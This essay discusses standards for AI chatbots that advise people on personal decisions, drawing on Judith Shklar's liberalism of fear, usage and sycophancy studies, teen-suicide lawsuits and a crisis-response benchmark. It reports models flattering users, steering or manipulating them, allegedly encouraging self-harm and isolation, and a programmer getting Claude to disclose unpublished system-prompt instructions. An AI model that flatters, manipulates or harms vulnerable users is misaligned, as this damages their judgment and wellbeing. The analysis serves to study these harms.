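# Standards for AI systems that advise people on personal decisions: avoiding cruelty, manipulation and arbitrary influence

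## What AI advisors are and how far people rely on them

An AI advisor is an artificial intelligence system that a person uses to help decide a personal matter, such as whether to leave a partner, take a job in another city or forgive a friend. A few products exist only for this purpose, but most AI advisors are general chatbots, like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that people also use for other tasks, such as making spreadsheets. Which standards should govern their advice is an open question. One proposal is to first make sure that advisors do not treat people cruelly, manipulate them or sway them arbitrarily, and only then ask how advisors could make people wiser or happier. This order of priorities comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that politics should prevent cruelty and fear before it pursues any ideal. Judging the proposal requires knowing where the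 advice comes from and how much weight people give it.

### How an advisor arrives at its advice

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. At this stage, the model can continue a letter to an advice columnist as readily as the columnist's reply. What it has learned about marriages and careers comes from the people who wrote the text, few of whom had this use in mind, and from the developer, who chooses which text to include.

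Further training turns the model into an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the common method. People rate the model's replies, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce replies that the second one scores highly. So the raters, and whoever tells them what to look for, shape the advice. Most ratings record what someone liked at the moment of reading, which is one reason models learn to flatter.

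Developers no longer train models on ratings alone. They also write down how a model should behave (Anthropic has a "constitution", OpenAI a "Model Spec") and generate training examples from the document. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude sided with users too readily when they asked about relationships. To correct this, the company's researchers collected the ways real users push back against an unwelcome answer and built artificial dilemmas from them. Claude then drafted two replies to each dilemma, and a separate copy of Claude graded the drafts against the constitution. In this process, the company's staff decide what counts as good relationship advice, because they wrote both the constitution and the dilemmas.

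The system prompt comes next. It is a block of instructions that the operator (the company running the product, which may or may not have trained the model) puts before every conversation. Users do not normally see it, and the operator can change it without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of Claude's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared successive versions and found that the September 2026 edition had gained a long passage on song lyrics, within days of the news that music publishers were suing Anthropic. An automated summary that Willison published also listed a deletion. The prompt no longer included rules against thanking users for reaching out and inviting them to keep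 talking, which had served to discourage dependency. Training may have made those rules redundant, so the deletion does not show that Claude now fosters dependence, but a person who confides in Claude every evening would have had little reason to notice it. Willison also got Claude to describe other instructions, including some on memory and tools, that are missing from the published text.

Instructions to an AI system can conflict, so developers rank them. OpenAI has described a scheme in which a small set of hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, applies to everyone. Developers and users can override a larger set of defaults. For example, a user who asks to be roasted should generally get that, despite a default policy against abuse.

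The last input is the user's own words, in this chat and in earlier ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources from which the chatbot may draw. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when the same user asks what to have for lunch. The same mechanism applies to an old complaint about a husband. Users have some control over this. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 explain that people can edit what Claude remembers, topic by topic, and that health and beliefs stay out unless the user opts in, but Anthropic chose to have memory on by default for individual plans. If a particular setting is on, OpenAI may also use a person's chats and saved memories to improve its models, so what someone confides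 to one advisor can help train a later one.

### How often people ask, and for what

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of monthly users of conversational AI at more than a billion. Personal advice makes up a modest share of this use. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found 37,657, or roughly 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. An automated grader detected flattery in 9% of the guidance conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. In 22%, people mentioned having sought support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. Some said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

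Counting the topics people ask about doesn't show how much of the thinking they want the model to do. One person might ask for the usual arguments about leaving a job, while another asks whether to leave. Cheng and colleagues built a typology around this difference. They call a request "oracle" use when the person wants the model to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or wording itself, and they pair each kind of oracle use with an alternative that leaves this last step to the person. The examples in the table are theirs.

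| What the person is doing | Handing it over | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a belief about oneself or others | "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | "List common reasons for procrastination" |
| Judging what is right or reasonable | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Deciding what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
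| Acting, by speaking to someone | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

The researchers had a language model sort prompts into these eight categories, plus a ninth for everything else; it agreed with human annotators a little over 70% of the time. They first applied it to about 68,000 public prompts, most from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the rest from ThoughtTrace, a smaller set from 2026. Among the personal questions in both sets, people who wanted to understand someone or judge a situation asked for the answer outright more than 90% of the time. When they wanted help with a decision, they asked the model to choose only about 45% of the time.

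Public collections over-represent enthusiasts and rarely cover any one person for long, so Cheng and colleagues also asked people to run their own chat histories through the sorting tool and share the resulting labels. Fifty-two Americans did, covering 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. In this group, the odds that a personal question took the oracle form rose by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, someone who began by asking half of their personal questions in that form would ask about 58% that way a year later. Requests for decisions and for readings of other people's behaviour rose, while requests for a range of options fell.

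The significance of this trend is less clear. Oracle requests stayed flat as a share of all the donors' messages, partly because people asked for fewer ghost-written texts. Without the writing requests, the share rose. WildChat showed no overall increase in the year it covers. Of the 932 people who began the survey, only 52 remained as donors after screening for regular personal use and after most of those who qualified dropped out. The growth in volume is clearer. Each donor's messages roughly doubled every year, and the number of oracle requests grew slightly faster.

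The donors tended to underestimate how often they asked AI to decide for them. Asking for a decision was their most common use, but they had ranked it third. They had ranked asking for different perspectives second, but it was next to last. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. After seeing their records, nearly all accepted them as accurate and many disliked what they saw; one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they would hand over less in future, though nobody checked whether they did. Yet 25 thought their overall use of AI was about right, while 23 thought it was too much, and the largest group wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own reasoning.

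People make oracle requests partly because of what they believe about machines. In a further experiment, 520 participants discussed a pending decision with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the partner labelled as an AI and 11.1% of messages to the one labelled as human. Both partners were language models, but the one playing a human had different instructions, so the difference cannot be attributed to the label alone. The researchers also trained small models to hold back from verdicts and leave the decision to the user, then showed people pairs of replies. People chose the restrained reply 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The latter figure was not reliably above chance.

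### Whether people act on the advice

People who ask an AI to make a decision for them may not follow it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative British sample of 2,302 people each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight discussed their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. Across the eight advice groups, the researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safe practice, whether those instructions called for concrete steps or general advice, and whether the model had the participant's details and questionnaire answers.

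Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups reported having followed the advice. In the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions, 59.5% did. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect a general readiness to try what a friendly chatbot suggests, or to report having tried it. The researchers also graded the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More troublingly, people reported following more than 60% of even the highest-stakes advice, and the researchers found no statistical sign that people grew more cautious as the stakes rose.

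Of the three things the researchers varied, only personal information made a reliable difference, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the model had only a questionnaire to draw on, whereas a commercial chatbot with memory may have years of conversation.

Following the advice did people little measurable good. Participants who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight after the chat than those who discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups were indistinguishable. Personalised advice left people somewhat better off than impersonal advice, but no better off than a talk about hobbies. In every group, symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened in about 6 to 8% of participants. The trial does not support the idea that a chat about one's problems improves well-being, or the idea that it is generally dangerous. The trial was unlikely to detect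 the worst dangers, because it tested one short conversation in a general population and a filter removed harmful replies before anyone read them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one harmful reply.

All the figures on following advice are self-reported. Participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and some will have "followed" advice to do what they already had in mind. The trial also had no group that discussed the same problems with a friend, so it cannot show whether people defer to a chatbot more than they would to a person after a 20-minute conversation.

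### When reliance goes wrong

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it *could* lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. In a severe case of the first kind, the model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic when the paper came out, which gave the team access to conversations that outsiders rarely get to analyse. A Claude model did the grading so that no researcher read individual chats.

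Severe cases were rare. A severe risk to beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the work gives rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, with mild cases of each kind in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were much higher for personal subjects than the average, which is lowered by the large number of programming questions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. Even small rates can produce large totals. By the paper's estimate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk to beliefs.

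Signs that the harm had actually occurred were even rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The cases involving actions include people who sent a lover or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have little reason to return and tell it so.

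In most of these cases, users had explicitly asked for what they got. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's judgments or used its words, but users who had adopted false beliefs still approved. This is a problem for an industry that trains its models partly on ratings. The share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk in user feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, though a change in who leaves feedback would be enough to explain it.

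Most use looks healthier. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on an independent study in which a Stanford group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. In more than half, someone delegated a task that affects other people or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it unchanged. The study covered tasks of every kind, including legal and financial work, so it is weaker evidence about people who seek advice on personal decisions, such as whether their marriage is over.

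If developers built AI advisors to give the advice users approve of, they would be rewarding some of the worst conversations in Sharma's sample. Telling developers to aim for good advice does not settle much either, since Anthropic's own researchers list "What is good AI guidance?" among their unanswered questions. It may be easier to agree on what an AI advisor must never do to the people it influences. Such limits matter because most people in the British trial said they had done what the chatbot suggested, even when the stakes were high.

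## Why preventing cruelty comes first: Judith Shklar's argument

Judith Shklar, a professor of government at Harvard who died in 1992, built a theory of politics around limits of this kind and called it the liberalism of fear. Walzer writes in *On Negative Politics* that its sources were the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century and her own escape from the Gestapo. She had governments in mind, so anyone applying her argument to an AI advisor has to work out which parts still hold.

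### Cruelty as the worst evil

*Putting Cruelty First* (Shklar, 1982) begins with a Catholic friend who asked Shklar, with some irritation, why liberals must reduce everything to cruelty. The friend hated cruelty too, but a believer has to rank pride as the worst sin because it rejects God and the other sins grow from it. People who put cruelty first judge it as a wrong that one creature does to another, and they accept no higher purpose as an excuse for it. Shklar and her friend could condemn all the same vices and still disagree about which one to prevent first.

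In that essay, Shklar defines cruelty as deliberately causing physical pain to a weaker creature so that it will feel "anguish and fear". *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) broadens her definition to include emotional pain, though only "secondarily", and to cover any purpose the stronger party may have. Edward Hall's *Complacent and Conservative?* (2023) suggests that both definitions describe the public cruelty typical of political life, not private spite. Invernizzi's *Putting Public Cruelty First* argues that cruelty becomes public when a lasting institutional arrangement makes some people weak and others powerful.

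Hall points out that the definition doesn't settle whether an attempt to hurt someone is cruel if it causes no pain, and that it seems to include public health measures that hurt people for good reasons. These gaps don't trouble him much, because new forms of cruelty will appear and a rigid definition would miss them. Both versions of the definition require a deliberate act, so they are hard to apply when a program produces the hurtful words.

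Shklar starts from a greatest evil to avoid, a *summum malum*, whereas many political theories start from a greatest good to pursue, a *summum bonum*. She contrasts her view with two more hopeful kinds of liberalism. John Locke's followers imagine sturdy citizens who stand up for their natural rights, while John Stuart Mill's see a free society as a place where people develop their characters. Shklar thought both were genuinely liberal and that all three views shared the aim of letting adults run as much of their own lives as they can "without fear or favor", as long as they don't limit the same freedom for others.

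Shklar wanted everyone to be able to make decisions "without fear or favor," a phrase usually used of a judge or an official who yields neither to threats nor to the hope of reward. Her standard concerns the conditions under which people choose, so someone who leaves a good job for a silly reason may still meet it. Applying it to advice would mean checking whether the user was free to reject a suggestion before judging whether the suggestion was wise.

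Putting cruelty first also allows criticism without an account of the ideal. Kaufmann (2020), in *Conflict in Political Liberalism*, compares Shklar with John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what rational people would choose in a hypothetical "original position", and with Charles Mills, who wanted philosophers to start from real injustices such as racism. In Kaufmann's view, Mills still needs Rawls's ideal to explain what makes those injustices wrong, whereas Shklar has her own standard, the evil to be avoided. This may be unfair to Mills, but a standard like Shklar's would be useful for AI advisors because nobody has a settled account of ideal advice.

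### The argument in steps

Shklar worked through history and literature and did not write numbered proofs. Still, her argument comes down to something like this:

1. Power is unequal wherever there is politics.
2. People with unchecked power tend to abuse it, and the weak suffer most.
3. People disagree about the good life, but nearly everyone fears cruelty and has reason to want it restrained.
4. Fear of cruelty destroys the freedom that people need to pursue any good life.
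5. So restraining the powerful comes before promoting an ideal.

The claim about unequal power is the easiest to support. Any government needs people who can command the police and the courts, and everyone else must live with their orders. Shklar therefore took "the weak and the powerful" as the basic units of political life, rather than reasoning citizens or friends and enemies. Kaufmann, in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar (1928–1992)*, describes this inequality as a necessary feature of any political setting and as what makes cruelty possible.

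Shklar based her claim about abuse on the historical record. Two of her main sources, the French writers Montaigne and Montesquieu, had been magistrates in Bordeaux, and both wanted to leave judges as little discretion as possible. Shklar writes that they trusted no ruling class, "certainly not their own". Both also wrote about the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Montesquieu observed that the conquerors had convinced themselves that their victims were not fully human, since otherwise they might have had to doubt that they themselves were Christians. People who abuse power can often justify it to themselves, so their good opinion of themselves does not protect others. Shklar wanted protection to come from outside, through law, the repeated division of power, and voluntary associations strong enough to resist.

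The claim that people can recognise the worst has drawn more criticism. The political theorist Corey Robin accused Shklar of assuming that everyone would quickly agree about cruelty. Hall calls this reading "extraordinarily tone-deaf", and Shklar's texts support him. She wrote that a nearly universal fear gives the prohibition of cruelty an immediate appeal but cannot justify it. To justify it, we have to ask whether it would help the vast majority of people to meet "their known needs and wants". She thought that followers of Kant and utilitarians could both accept this test. She also allowed an exception for cruelty that prevents greater cruelty. Her Catholic friend can therefore still think that pride is worse, as long as he agrees that he, too, would be better off if nobody could torture him.

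Shklar puts preventing cruelty first because the fear it causes undermines people's freedom. Following Montesquieu, she described the subjects of a despot as living in a "permanent state of foreboding", in which they react without choosing. Someone in that state cannot develop their character as Mill hoped or claim the rights Locke defended. If fear left people's freedom intact, cruelty would be one bad thing among many, and a government could reasonably accept some of it for the sake of prosperity or virtue.

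### Which steps carry over to AI advisors

In 2025 the philosopher Matthieu Queloz used the liberalism of fear to criticise a proposal by another philosopher, Benjamin Lang, for AI advisors that would learn a user's values and help that person grow. Lang replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026). Their exchange shows how far each step of Shklar's argument applies to such advisors.

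Inequality of knowledge carries over well to AI advice. OpenAI's memory system for ChatGPT summarizes what it has learned about a user's work, hobbies, travel and community life. Users can read and correct this summary, which is a real safeguard, but they get no similar summary of how the model tends to advise people like them. Queloz worries that when a user and an advisor disagree over what the user really wants, the advisor can reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", which few people could check.

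Lang accepts the description but denies that it is a problem. He argues that overwhelming evidence *should* be hard to resist, and that nobody would object if thirty close friends or a shelf of old diaries pointed the same way. But thirty friends are separate sources who can contradict one another, and the owner of a diary keeps control of it, whereas an advisor is a single source that also selects the evidence. Lang's reply works for a user who can inspect the 132 occasions and see what the advisor left out, but it is much weaker for one who has to trust the count.

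The scale of AI advice strengthens the comparison with governments. A friend with harsh views on divorce can hurt a few people, most of whom have other friends, while a company can change a popular chatbot's instructions overnight for all its users. That power looks more like the standing arrangement Invernizzi describes than like private spite.

Shklar's concern with force doesn't carry over easily to AI advisors. Her main fear was of soldiers and police, and of "arbitrary, unexpected, unnecessary, and unlicenced acts of force". An AI advisor cannot arrest anyone, and its user can end the conversation. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the question of coercion still arises when an AI system keeps people from doing what they want, and that the potential coercers are the people who decide how the system behaves. That conclusion seems hasty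 for personal advice. If a chatbot refuses to draft a cutting message to someone's sister, the user can write it without help. A refusal starts to resemble coercion when people have no alternative, for instance because every major system follows the same rule.

Shklar's *Rights in the Liberal Tradition*, a little-known 1991 lecture that is central to Hall's reading, gives a better basis for applying her argument beyond the state. In it, she asks for freedom from "intimidation from either public or private agents" and objects to concentrations of social power that make people afraid of losing their work, health care or education. Her view therefore covers companies, at least when people fear them, though whether political standards should bind private firms is a separate dispute. However, most people are not afraid of their chatbot, and users rated the riskier conversations in Sharma's sample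 higher than average. Anyone who extends Shklar's argument to chatbots has to explain why an argument about fear should also cover conversations that people enjoy.

There is also less evidence of abuse. Shklar could draw on centuries of misgovernment, while AI advisors have existed for only a few years, and their best-known fault, flattery, does not come from any wish to hurt. Developers also face competitors, courts and journalists. The weaker claim that unchecked power gradually comes to serve whoever holds it is still plausible. It is enough to justify inspection, though perhaps not the degree of suspicion that Shklar reserved for the police. Lang replies that an advisor built to his design would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could not steer it. He admits that making companies follow the design is a separate problem, and that compliance is hard to verify. Shklar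 would have asked for an outside check on that compliance.

A global chatbot's users, if anything, disagree more about the good life than a state's citizens do, since they include devout and secular people in many countries. People can still recognise extreme cruelty without a theory of wellbeing. They can see, for example, that an advisor must not mock a suicidal teenager. Cruelty is harder to identify when an adult daughter asks whether to cut off her mother, because some people would see the break as a rescue and others as cruelty to the mother. Shklar's argument therefore supports a short list of prohibitions better than a full code for advice.

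### From fear to manipulation and arbitrary influence

The remaining step, from fear to lost freedom, has to change the most. If fear is bad partly because it takes decisions away from people, then other ways the strong do this are bad for a similar reason. A concern with cruelty therefore leads to a concern with manipulation. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) describes the dilemma that makes this issue pressing. People who face too many complex decisions may be overwhelmed, but if they hand the decisions to AI agents, outsiders may control how the options appear without having to threaten anyone.

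Shklar herself partly connected cruelty with deception. In the 1991 lecture she described individuals as intimidated by weapons and "battered by propaganda". In 1982 she ranked hypocrisy and self-deception high among the vices because they make cruelty easier. Her example was Uzbek, the tyrant of Montesquieu's *Persian Letters*, who believes that the women he torments in his harem all love him. In this case dishonesty matters more as what Shklar calls "an aid to cruelty" than as an offence against truth.

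An advisor could manipulate people without aiding cruelty. Suppose it gently steers lonely users away from joining clubs and towards another evening of conversation, which they enjoy. Nobody is in pain or afraid. Even the broader idea of freedom that Hall borrows from Bernard Williams, a philosopher who took up Shklar's view, does not quite fit this case. For Williams, people are unfree when they are in someone else's power and so do what that person intends even when they do not want to. These users want to keep talking because the advisor has shaped what they want. Condemning the steering requires a further premise, that getting around a person's judgment wrongs them even if it never hurts them.

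Queloz's version of the argument depends on this premise. For him, the worst evil of personalized advisors is that someone could use them to "manipulate their users under conditions of unequal power", and from this he derives three political constraints on their design. This puts manipulation where Shklar put cruelty. Manipulation may well deserve a high place, but Shklar's support for putting cruelty first does not carry over to it, because people do not fear manipulation as they fear torture, and they agree much less about what it is.

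Concern with arbitrary influence departs from Shklar in another way. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies an idea from the republican tradition to AI. The philosopher Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known modern defender, defines domination as having the capacity to interfere in another person's choices "with impunity and at will". In the standard example, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere tomorrow. By the same reasoning, a company that could tilt its chatbot's advice without anyone stopping it would dominate its users even if it never tilted the advice.

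Shklar also distrusted unchecked power, but mainly because its holders were likely to abuse it. If a master were certain to stay kind, her objection would lose much of its force, while the republican objection would be unaffected. Hall also warns against overstating the resemblance, because many republicans regard a well-ordered state as the citizens' partner, and Shklar would not have trusted a state that far. In practice, both views support outside checks on AI companies. But a company's long record of decent advice might reassure a follower of Shklar, though it should not reassure a republican at all.

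### The charge of complacency

Some critics think a politics of avoiding the worst is too modest. The historian Samuel Moyn calls Shklar's late work a "beautifully honed but ultimately complacent version of Cold War liberalism". Katrina Forrester, a historian of political thought, argues that it reduced political morality to a minimum and undermined the case for redistributing wealth. Parts of Shklar's 1982 essay could encourage this criticism. She describes Montaigne's loyalty to institutions he despised as "the conservatism of universal disgust, if it is conservatism at all". She also warns that hatred of cruelty can breed contempt for humanity and lead to "an ethic for isolates".

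She was listing the costs of the view, however, and Hall shows that she did not share Montaigne's resignation. In the 1991 lecture she says that liberals of fear favour reducing "every form of social inequality", because inequality lets some people intimidate others. Her hostility to free-market conservatism also runs from her first book in 1957 to *The Faces of Injustice* in 1990, where she rejects Friedrich Hayek's claim that the outcome of a free market cannot be unjust. Hall also points out that putting the prevention of cruelty first still lets people pursue grander aims, so long as they do not bring back cruelty in doing so.

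Hall then challenges Shklar's radical critics. He says that if they accept her warning about cruel means, it is hard to see what they are disputing, and if they reject it, everyone else should worry. This is too simple, because ordinary taxation also coerces unwilling people, and Shklar's own programme of reducing inequality would need a good deal of it. The two sides disagree about how much coercion a given reform is worth, and the rule against cruelty doesn't decide that. But Hall's defence succeeds as a reading of Shklar, who did not support the status quo.

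Two further objections bear more directly on AI. Walzer argues that a defensive politics also needs hope, since people build defences around something they value. A rule against manipulating users likewise depends on a modest ideal, that their own judgment is worth protecting. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni objects that the liberalism of fear differs less from other theories as it takes on more values. Hall concedes that there is "something to be said" for this. Each step from cruelty to manipulation, and then to arbitrary influence, makes the theory more useful for judging AI advisors but loses some of the near-universal agreement that was its main attraction.

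A developer could use the theory complacently, by banning cruel replies and considering the work finished. But some people told Claude they had come to it because they could not afford a professional. On Hall's reading, Shklar would have counted that lack of access, as well as the chatbot's replies, among the conditions to change.

### Injustice and the people who complain

In *The Faces of Injustice*, Shklar asks who decides whether a harm is an injustice or merely bad luck. The powerful tend to call it bad luck, because then they don't have to act. She says people commit passive injustice when they could stop a wrong but ignore it. Her test is whether someone could have prevented or reduced the harm, whatever its cause.

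By Shklar's test, a user's request does not by itself excuse an AI company that knew of a harmful pattern and could reasonably have changed it. Companies might otherwise blame users for the harm in Sharma's worst cases, since most of those users had asked for what they got.

She also thought that officials should "at least initially, credit the voice of the victim" before that of the accused, even though the complaint may prove unfounded. AI companies hear mostly from people who still use the product. To listen in Shklar's sense, a company would have to seek out people who stopped using its chatbot because they regretted following its advice, and people who never used it but were affected by it, such as a partner who received a message it had written.

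Scholars disagree about whether Shklar's work on injustice belongs to the liberalism of fear. Hall thinks it does, because powerless people's testimony shows where the cruelty is. Douglass (2023), in *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear*, replies that Shklar never mentions the liberalism of fear in her writings on injustice, and that the two can conflict. Citizens who come to regard injustice as the greater evil may tolerate cruelty in the fight against it. *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance* also finds tensions around passive injustice. In its reading, Shklar asks citizens for four political virtues, including a healthy apprehension of state power and a tolerance that restrains itself. A duty to step in whenever one sees a wrong is hard to reconcile with that restraint.

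Douglass's worry applies in practice to AI advisors. A system instructed to prevent every injustice it encounters might report a user's brother for cheating on his taxes, or press a hesitant woman to confront her employer. It would need more information about people's lives and have to interfere in them more often. Shklar saw the same danger in governments, and wanted officials to correct passive injustice only where doing so did not create a power more frightening than the injustice itself.

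## Cruelty: how advice can inflict or license suffering

Shklar's definition of cruelty requires intent to cause pain. An AI advisor can write something as vicious as a human bully would, but philosophers disagree about whether a language model can mean anything by its words. A standard that required proof of a machine's intentions might never apply. There are three ways around this problem, and they lead to different rules.

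### Who is cruel when a machine hurts someone

One answer is that only people can be cruel, and the system is their instrument. A user who gets a chatbot to write an abusive message is cruel, and so is an operator who instructs a companion app to belittle anyone who tries to leave. This answer keeps the word's usual meaning and makes clear whom to blame, but it covers few of the cases that have reached the courts. In Shklar's definition, the stronger party inflicts pain to get something, and an AI company that wants longer conversations gains nothing from its users' suffering or death. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer involved in the litigation against OpenAI, accuses AI companies of "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Even if he is right, the companies chose the design without choosing to cause pain.

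On another view, an institution can be cruel even if nobody in it is. Invernizzi lists four marks of public cruelty: a lasting gap between strong and weak, harm that passes through institutions or laws, suffering that is arbitrary or unnecessary, and fear as a general condition. One example is a man in an American immigration detention centre who, by his fiancée's account, received his antidepressants only after he had attempted suicide. Each official involved may just have followed a procedure. An AI company can show the first three marks, though fear is mostly missing. A few employees write rules that affect millions of people, and the suffering caused by a harmful reply is unnecessary if a different instruction would have prevented it.

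A third answer defines cruelty as suffering caused by a stronger party, whatever that party intended. This covers cases that the other answers miss, but it also covers a doctor who gives a patient bad news, so it has to be limited to needless suffering.

The third answer is the best starting point for writing standards, because a tester can recognise a harmful reply without knowing anybody's intentions. The institutional answer then helps settle who must act. This is usually the company, once it knows about a harmful pattern and can change it. Calling the company itself cruel is a more serious charge, and would require evidence that people there knew what was happening and carried on.

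### Encouraging self-harm: the court cases

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a California high school student who died by suicide in spring 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's suicide coach and systematically isolated him from his loved ones when he talked about his mental health.

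Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, makes a related claim about his son Mathias, who died in April 2026 aged 15. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, offered the boy dark ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. It also alleges that the chatbot agreed to schedule social media posts for after his death. Habib told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that these conversations led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

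The two families describe a coach and a mentor, and they allege harm that came through attention and apparent understanding. Neither family's main complaint is that the chatbot mocked their child, so a rule that banned only insults and threats would not have covered either case.

In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death, which it called a tragedy, and argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT was not responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had described risk factors going back several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is accurate, it doesn't settle much, because each time ChatGPT had to repeat the recommendation was also a sign that it wasn't working. On the day the Raines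 sued, OpenAI had acknowledged on its website that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Courts have decided very little so far. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a case list on an app maker's website, reports that as of 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The only substantive ruling on the list came in May 2025, in a family's suit over a death against Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected, at that early stage, the company's argument that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. The ruling did not address whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI later settled with families who had sued it, and the courts dismissed those cases without a trial in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI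 Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported the company's bankruptcy the same month.

The cases against OpenAI are still at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought together twelve of them, including the Raines' suit. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the families' lead lawyers only in August. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a product. If it is a product, the families may be able to win by showing that its design was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

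State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state might win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest thing for the families to prove.

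### How models respond to people in crisis

The lawsuits involve a tiny fraction of the people at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models treat people in this position. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation came with a checklist of what a good reply would do, such as naming a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians then rewrote most of the items, added many of their own and weighted each item by importance. Three language models, whose verdicts the researchers had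 compared with clinicians', marked the replies of 25 models. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its replies earned.

The median model scored 71.4% and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Reference replies that the clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%, though the clinicians could see the checklists.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best result by any model |
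|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to usable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Models seldom wrote anything harmful and mostly failed by doing too little. In 35.3% of conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one of the clinicians' items about getting help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, while 5.5% offered none. The usual fault was generic or incomplete guidance.

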